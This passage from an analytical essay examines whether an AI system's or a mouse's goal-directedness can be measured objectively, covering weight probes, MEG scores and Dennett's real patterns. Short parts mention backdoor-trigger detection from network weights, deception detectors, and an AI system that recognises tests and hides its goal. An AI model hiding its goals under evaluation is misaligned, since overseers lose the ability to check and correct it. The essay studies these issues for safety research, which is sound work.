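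However, the weights determine everything such a network does, so anyone who has them can run the network on points from both tasks and see which task it performs well. Unless the same network would solve both tasks, the weights must contain this information, and the probes failed to extract it.

A tiny network that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$ and then by a weight $v$ shows how this can happen. Suppose one task requires the output $vwx$ to rise with $x$ and the other requires it to fall. Networks trained on the first task have two positive weights or two negative ones, depending on where training started, and networks trained on the second have one of each. If all four combinations are equally common and the weights are similar in size, neither weight alone indicates the task. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, and logistic regression,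 a standard way of fitting one, would do no better than chance. The sign of the product $vw$ always identifies the task, since it is positive for the first and negative for the second.

A goal is harder to identify from the weights of a larger network. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) notes that rearranging the neurons within a hidden layer changes the weights but not what the network computes. Ten hidden neurons can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders. A nonlinear probe could in principle learn to ignore the order, but 1,000 examples may be too few. Rajcic and Søgaard don't report how many layers or neurons their networks had, so it's hard to tell how much this matters for their networks.

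Probes on activations avoid much of the problem when they study a single trained network, because the positions of its neurons are fixed. The maps decoded from GPT-OSS-20B came from activations, as did the evidence for Xu and Rivera's classifier of language models. A failure to compare the raw weights of many separately trained networks is therefore little evidence about either result.

Other researchers have managed to read tasks from weights. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, trained thousands of networks to imitate simple machines and gave their raw weights to ordinary classifiers, with 1,000 networks for each machine:

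| Classifier | Accuracy with 5 machines | Accuracy with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 46% |
| Naive Bayes | 99% | 23% |
| Random forest | 100% | 5% |
| Decision tree | 87% | 3% |
| Guessing | 20% | 1% |

Clemens also tried to detect networks with a hidden trigger that reversed their output. For one machine, a naive Bayes classifier was right every time. For another, all six classifiers scored between 48% and 55%, close to chance, although the networks with the trigger behaved differently. If he had tested only that machine, he might have concluded that weights don't reveal triggers.

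Results also depend on how researchers summarise the weights. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) tried to identify which of five image collections a network had learned from. A linear classifier given separate statistics for each layer did nearly as well as a deep network, but it did worse when given statistics for all the weights together. Logistic regression did no better than guessing. In *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research* (2025), by contrast, a deep network did poorly at a similar task and naive Bayes did best.

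The task is easier if the networks are related. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) found that even a linear classifier on a single layer often works for models fine-tuned from a common ancestor. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models are fine-tuned on 50 of 100 image classes and a classifier has to identify which 50. In *The Reference Matters* (2026), the best method was right 96.8% of the time for one family of models and 77.9% for another, compared with 65.8% and 50.5% for simple statistics of the weights.

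These classifiers identified what a network had learned from, which is not a goal in the sense that matters for safety. A classifier that correctly labelled the coin agent "trained to collect coins" would still have been wrong about where the agent was going. The same limit applies to Rajcic and Søgaard's networks. They sort points into two groups and don't act in an environment, so even if the probes had succeeded, they would have identified only a task.

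### One goal in many forms

Their experiment fits better with multiple realisability, the view that different mechanisms can underlie the same goal. Two mice might both seek cheese, one by remembering where it lay and the other by comparing smells at each step. A probe trained on the first mouse's memory would find nothing in the second. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a single system may contain several such mechanisms.

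How serious a problem multiple realisability is depends on the systems. Gemma-3-27B moved information about the rhyme to the line break, while two other language models of similar ability kept attending back to the rhyming word. But Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of planning channels in five separately trained Sokoban networks. Multiple realisability makes it risky to use a probe on a new system without checking it there. Researchers can still study each system separately, though this is slower.

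Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse that represents cheese only as "something yellow" raises a different problem. If cheese is the only yellow thing in its world, the mouse finds cheese every time. Yet a perfect scan of its brain would show a representation of yellow but nothing connecting it with cheese. A second mouse with an identical brain might have grown up where the only yellow thing was maize. If we say the first mouse seeks cheese and the second seeks maize, the difference lies entirely in their surroundings.

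The scan is the better guide for predicting behaviour, since both mice will head for a yellow bar of soap in the grid. Someone who wants to know why the mouse has this habit, or what its training rewarded, needs to know about the cheese. A researcher therefore has to decide which question she is asking before she can say whether the scan found the goal. She also needs to study the environment to discover that an object can be yellow without being cheese.

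### Tracking progress without storing the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that an agent needs no stored goal. Their biological evidence is brain activity that El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) found in mice, which tracks progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this as a sign that the mice learn a general structure for the task, which can guide them to several different outcomes.

The conclusion goes further than the finding supports. Suppose a cell fires when a mouse is halfway to its reward, whether the reward is near or far. A researcher can't tell from that cell alone what the reward is. But something has to determine where halfway is, such as a memory of the reward's location stored elsewhere in the brain, a habitual sequence of moves or a cue in the maze. Finding cells that track progress doesn't rule out other cells that represent the destination, just as a failed probe doesn't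 show that information is absent.

The finding does count against assuming that every goal-directed system must contain a representation of its goal. The language model that keeps rereading the task in its prompt may be another system without one. A progress signal could even help identify a goal. A researcher could watch where the signal reaches its end, then move things around and see whether the end point moves with the food, the place or the last turn.

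### Evidence that narrows the candidates

Chosen experiments work best alongside evidence of what the agent believes, since a mouse that ignores a change may not have noticed it. A readable internal map could show whether the mouse noticed the change, provided that changing the map also changes the mouse's path. One assumption behind Amin and Singh's method is that the agent responds optimally to each new environment. Evidence from the map would replace that assumption with something a researcher can check.

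Internal evidence can also help distinguish an agent's goals from its irrationality. For example, the mouse that avoids cheese in the light isn't just following a fixed rule if its brain compares the likely results of several moves before choosing one. If that comparison favours the lit cheese but a separate reflex overrides it, panic explains the behaviour better than a dislike of lit cheese. An observer could still call the favoured result "bad" and say that the mouse chooses badly, but she would have to agree about which moves it would make without the reflex, so the dispute would no longer affect any prediction.

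Researchers also need behaviour to find goals that nobody thought to look for inside a network, such as the maze-solving network's tendency to move towards the top right corner. Probes depend on behaviour too, for their training examples. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. Before using the dog as a training example for a deception detector, a researcher would have to find out which, for example by checking whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical.

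If an AI system recognises tests and hides its goal, its behaviour under test can't provide reliable labels for a probe, and a probe trained on simpler systems may not work on it. Researchers can train systems with known hidden goals and check whether a probe detects them, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that the motives and beliefs of specially trained models are about as hard to establish as those of ordinary ones.

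## Whether dependence on a model rules out objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness scores aren't objective, but they don't define "objective", and their conclusion follows only on some meanings of the word. An objective result could be *description-free*, meaning that it holds however anyone describes the system; *shared*, meaning that everyone who uses the same description gets the same result; or *stable*, meaning that it stays much the same under any reasonable description.

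The description-free ideal comes from ordinary experience. A room can feel hot to one person and cold to another, but its temperature doesn't depend on either of them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel used the phrase "view from nowhere" for a conception of the world that is independent of every perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* rates any science's chances of achieving it as fairly slim.

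Rajcic and Søgaard are right that goal-directedness scores fall short of this ideal. But so do most other measurements, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that measurement depends on the instruments used. To single out goal-directedness, they need to show that it fails a less demanding standard. One such standard is that different people get the same result. Goal-directedness scores meet it, because two people who put the same mouse, goal and options into the formula get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard rely on this standard when they criticise people's readings of agents' reasoning logs as subjective.

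Stability matters most in practice, because a developer can't rely on a score that an equally reasonable formal model would reverse. Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of an AI model, which requires at least stability. Abel and colleagues reject the idea that agency is independent of how a system is described, and need only for people using the same reference frame to get the same results. They leave open how much verdicts vary between defensible frames.

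### The comparison with velocity

A natural reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is to compare goal-directedness with velocity, which is defined only relative to a frame. A passenger who walks forwards at 1 metre per second through a train moving at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Once an observer has chosen a frame, the answer is fixed. Similarly, once a researcher has chosen the goal and the two options for the mouse that goes to the cheese eight times in ten, she can't choose its score, which is 0.19. Researchers can therefore share a result that depends on a model.

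Physics also has exact rules for converting between frames, so nobody has to measure the passenger again. Here we just add 30. The rule is more complicated near the speed of light, but it is just as exact.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) also has a conversion rule for some changes of model. For a single decision, the score depends only on how often the mouse goes to the cheese and on the share of the listed options that lead there. The signed score and that share are enough to work out how often the mouse goes to the cheese, and from that the score for any other list of options. For example, a score of +0.19 with two options becomes +0.46 when the modeller splits "away" into two options. The unsigned score can't be converted this way, because a mouse that goes to the cheese 20% of the time also scores 0.19 with two options, but 0.04 after the split.

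No rule can convert a score for one goal into a score for another. A mouse that always goes left and a mouse that tosses a coin both score 0 for getting the cheese. For reaching the left-hand square, the first mouse scores 0.69 and the second scores 0. A conversion rule would have to turn the same 0 into two different numbers. To get the score for the new goal, a researcher has to calculate it from the mouse's full policy.

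Scores for how strongly a system pursues particular stated goals don't need a rule for converting one into another, just as a train's speed and weight don't need one. But the analogy doesn't support a single number for how goal-directed a system is in general.

In another respect, the analogy with velocity makes Rajcic and Søgaard's argument look stronger than it is. A model of an agent can be wrong, whereas the train's frame of reference is no less accurate than the ground's. For example, a modeller who gives a stone the option of moving has made a mistake about the stone that an experiment could reveal.

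Even when a conversion rule exists, some comparisons lose their meaning. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, explains that science has little use for statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale. If there are two options, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores nearly ten times as much as one that goes 60% of the time, but if "away" is split, it scores only about three times as much. The first mouse scores higher either way, so in this case we can still say that it is more goal-directed, but not that it is ten times as goal-directed.

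### Patterns that are there to find

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives an account of how something can depend on a way of describing the world and still be real. It includes six pictures, each with ten rows of 90 dots. A program drew alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots, forming five black bars, and then added different amounts of random noise.

Listing all the dots in a picture takes 900 bits. A shorter method is to describe the bars and list the exceptions. Identifying $k$ wrong dots takes about $\log_2 \binom{900}{k}$ bits:

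| Wrong dots | Bits to identify them |
|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 70 |
| 225 (25%) | 725 |
| 450 (50%) | 895 |

The description also needs some bits for the bars and for the number of exceptions, so at 50% noise it is no shorter than the full list. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

The same calculation works for the mouse. Recording 1,000 of its choices between left and right takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knows where the cheese was each time and assumes the mouse goes there 80% of the time can record them in about 722 bits. The saving is 0.28 bits per run, which is the MEG score of 0.19 nats in different units. MEG therefore measures the size of a pattern in Dennett's sense. The saving doesn't depend on anyone noticing it, and no observer could expect to make a similar saving on a mouse that tosses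 a coin.

Dennett extends the idea to beliefs and desires using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer could predict its behaviour by calculating every cell for thousands of steps. If she realised that it was playing chess, she could instead work out White's best move and predict that. She would sometimes be wrong, but she would have far less work to do.

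Dennett therefore doesn't support the view that goals exist only in the observer. He attributes to Richard Rorty the view that the pattern of beliefs and desires is "only in the eyes of the beholders", and rejects it by comparing that pattern with astrology. Astrologers also have an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. The title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper suggests the view that Dennett rejects, but in the text they make the more moderate claim that a score reveals a relation between a system and a modelling framework. Dennett could agree, and add that the observer doesn't decide how well the framework fits the system.

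A real pattern also does not require a stored goal. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models, repeats Dennett's point that people believe the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. Probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief, but the concept is still useful for prediction.

### Two patterns in the same behaviour

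*Real Patterns* also contains the best support for the opposing reading. Dennett imagines two observers who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to the same person. They usually make the same predictions. When their predictions differ, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, and neither can find a way to improve. Dennett thinks that in such a case there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation is correct, and that the choice would be "up to the observer".

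He uses the example against Donald Davidson, who had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Temperatures on the two scales never conflict, because a formula converts one into the other. Brown and Jones do disagree, sometimes about important things Ella will do. The comparison with velocity has the same flaw when two models predict different behaviour.

Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, argues that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind. Rajcic and Søgaard need only the weaker claim that several interpretations can be equally good. They can accept that each pattern is real and still deny that any test finds the system's one true goal.

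But an observer may be able to do better than Brown and Jones. Suppose Brown thinks a mouse wants cheese, and Jones thinks it wants warmth. Over 100 runs, they make the same prediction 70 times and are right in 65 of those. In the other 30 runs, each is right 15 times. Each is right 80% of the time overall, so neither has the better record. A third observer could be confident when the two agree and give each prediction an even chance when they differ. Her probabilities fit the 100 runs better than either of theirs by about 11 nats, or odds of roughly 76,000 to 1.

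She thinks the mouse wants both things and that neither goal reliably determines what it does. The maze-solving network that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner was like this. So a tie between two interpretations can be a sign that both are incomplete. Brown and Jones might still prefer their own interpretations, which are less accurate but easier to use.

### Which interpretations are consistent

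McGregor and colleagues make the choice of interpretation explicit. In their framework, a theorist knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. She imagines an environment the system might believe it is in and a signal for success. She may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if its behaviour gives the highest possible probability of succeeding at least once in that environment.

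In a version of one of their examples, a mouse gets cheese on its first step with probability 0.9 and enters room X. Otherwise it gets nothing and enters room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart, and it doesn't know whether it got cheese. Lever A gives more cheese in X, but only lever B gives any in Y. If the goal is to get cheese at least once, the mouse should press B, even though it is probably in X. A mouse in X has already succeeded, so pressing A adds nothing, while pressing B raises the probability of success from 0.9 to 1.

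The theorist can therefore attribute this goal and these beliefs to a mouse that presses B, but not to one that presses A. A mouse that presses A might instead want as much cheese as possible, since A gives an average of 1.8 pieces and B gives 1. The theorist can propose any interpretation, but the mouse's behaviour determines whether that interpretation is consistent.

Consistency is a weak requirement, however. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one consistent interpretation, though it may be trivial. They also find no simple way to convert between interpretations. In standard decision theory, utility functions that represent the same preferences are related by fairly simple transformations, such as a change of units, whereas in their framework the environments and goals that fit the same behaviour can be completely different in character. They count this variety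 as a strength, because Dennett treats the intentional stance as optional.

Some interpretations do fail in a more concrete framework. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, let an observer choose a "good set" $G$ of states, which stands for the goal. If $h$ gives the next state, the system regulates successfully when there is a non-empty set $R$ inside $G$ such that

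$$h(x) \in R \quad \text{for every } x \in R.$$

Once the system is in $R$, it never leaves the good set. For example, suppose a thermostat warms the room by one degree per step when the temperature is below 20° and otherwise lets it cool by one degree. If the good set is 19° to 25°, the temperature stays inside it. If the good set is 22° to 25°, the temperature always falls to 21° and leaves it. One observer could consistently say that the thermostat aims for 19° to 25° and another that it aims for 19° to 20°, but neither could consistently say that it aims for 22° to 25°.

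Abel and colleagues call the commitments in a reference frame arbitrary. Virgo and colleagues differ in emphasis. They agree that the observer supplies the goal, but say that her choice isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that allow an interpretation are a real property of the system.

### Behaviour or structure

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, began a debate about whether goal-directedness belongs to a system's behaviour or to its internal structure. He argued that people care about goal-directedness because it helps predict whether an AI is safe, and that safety depends on behaviour. He concluded that two systems that behave alike in every possible situation must be equally goal-directed, even if one only looks up its responses in a table.

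His critics pointed out that this doesn't follow. Anger helps to predict whether somebody will throw a punch, but it is an internal state that a person can hide or fake. A goal could likewise be an internal cause of behaviour. One critic used the example of AlphaGo, which searches through possible games before it moves. Part of AlphaGo still plays very well without searching. A spectator might not notice whether the system was searching, but knowing this would help her predict its moves on unfamiliar boards.

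Shimi accepted that his argument probably failed, though he still thought that identical behaviour should mean identical goal-directedness. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he explained that he wanted a clearer account of the behaviour that goal-directed systems can produce. He wasn't denying that systems have beliefs and goals, and he thought researchers would probably need to look inside a system, because this may be the only practical way to find out what it will do. He said the main way he could be wrong is that nobody may be able to formalise the range of goal-directed behaviour. A commenter added that a deceptive system could imitate almost any behaviour for a while. Shimi replied that it would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it.

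The remaining disagreement concerns systems that behave identically in every situation, and nobody can confirm by observation that two systems do so. In practice, both sides would examine behaviour and internals, but the debate still affects what counts as a mistake. A probe result that conflicts with a system's complete behaviour is wrong if behaviour defines goal-directedness, but could be right if structure defines it.

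### Ranking the models

If some models are better than others, dependence on a model makes measurements less unstable than it otherwise would, because a researcher can discard the bad models and check whether the good ones give similar results.

One approach is to compare how well models predict behaviour that wasn't used to build them. A goal that only lists the mouse's past moves doesn't predict its next run. The test should include changed environments, because a habitual mouse and a mouse that wants cheese may behave differently only when the ice is reversed. But one model may predict better in some environments and a second model in others, so the researcher has to decide which environments matter for her purpose.

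Comparing predictions also shows which disagreements between models are about the mouse. Splitting the action "towards" into left-foot and right-foot versions changes the score, but not the predicted chance that the mouse reaches the cheese. Researchers could avoid this dependence on how actions are divided by comparing the models' probabilities for the same events, instead of their margins over a random guess.

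Simplicity can break some ties. We can add the length of a model to the length of the data when we use the model to encode it:

$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model}).$$

Assuming that the mouse wants cheese saves about 278 bits over 1,000 runs, so the assumption is worthwhile if stating the goal takes fewer bits than that. Over ten runs it saves fewer than three bits, which is hardly enough to state any goal. The length of a model depends on the language it is written in, but between any two general programming languages it differs by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. With enough data, that difference matters little if one model predicts better than another, but a lot if they predict equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, so simplicity can't distinguish a mouse that loves cheese from one that hates it and always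 chooses badly.

Dennett doesn't think the most accurate model is always the best choice. Jones may prefer a crude model that lets him make many quick bets, while Brown prefers a complicated one with fewer errors, and both can make money. A developer who wants to rule out a rare disaster has less reason to tolerate Jones's errors, so her purpose gives her a reason to choose Brown's model.

Researchers can also check whether independent tests agree. The sociologist Harry Collins used early attempts to detect gravitational waves to describe the difficulty of doing without such checks. Physicists couldn't tell whether a result was correct without a reliable detector, or whether a detector was reliable without knowing the correct result. Xu and Rivera had the same problem with their classifiers, because nobody had an agreed example of a goal-directed network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia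 of Philosophy, Allan Franklin replied to Collins that physicists can settle such disputes by calibrating their equipment, eliminating sources of error and using well-tested theory. Collins didn't accept that this made the results independent of perspective, but results can be stable without being independent in that way.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines two kinds of test by comparing an agent's moves with a map decoded from its activations. Agreement between tests is better evidence when they rest on different assumptions, because two tests that use the same grid and the same list of goals could both be wrong for the same reason. For the mouse, a stronger combination would be a MEG score, a test with spoiled cheese and an experiment that changes the mouse's internal representation of where the cheese is. One bad modelling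 choice would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answer in all three.

Disagreement between tests is harder to interpret for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that changing the context easily alters a language model's beliefs, and that these models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Two tests with different prompts might therefore disagree because the system behaved differently under each prompt. To separate this effect from that of the formal model, researchers would have to apply several formal models to the same recorded behaviour, then apply one formal model to behaviour under several prompts.

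### Results that would favour each side

Suppose several teams received the same recordings of 20 AI agents and the same stated goal. Each team would independently choose its own variables, options and measure, then rank the agents by goal-directedness and predict what they would do in a new environment. Twenty agents make 190 pairs, so two unrelated rankings would agree on the order of about 95 pairs.

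If the teams agreed on nearly all the pairs, and agents with higher scores pursued the goal more consistently in the new environment, the measurement would be stable in the way that matters to a developer. It would still depend on a description, and Rajcic and Søgaard's premises would be true, but those premises would give little reason to distrust the ranking.

If the teams disagreed and one predicted much better than the others, the choice of model would matter, but evidence could guide it. If they disagreed but a known formula could convert each team's ranking into the others', goal-directedness would be more like velocity, and it would be enough to state the frame, as Abel and colleagues advise.

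The best support for Rajcic and Søgaard would come from teams that kept ranking the agents differently despite using models that were equally simple and predicted equally well. Their case would be stronger still if tests of the agents' internals matched none of the rankings, or matched a different one for each agent. A researcher could then report how well each model fitted, but would have no good reason to say one agent was more goal-directed than another.

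The evidence so far covers only one team's definition. Everitt and colleagues found similar rankings of models across their four tasks, but this doesn't show whether another team's definition would put the models in the same order.
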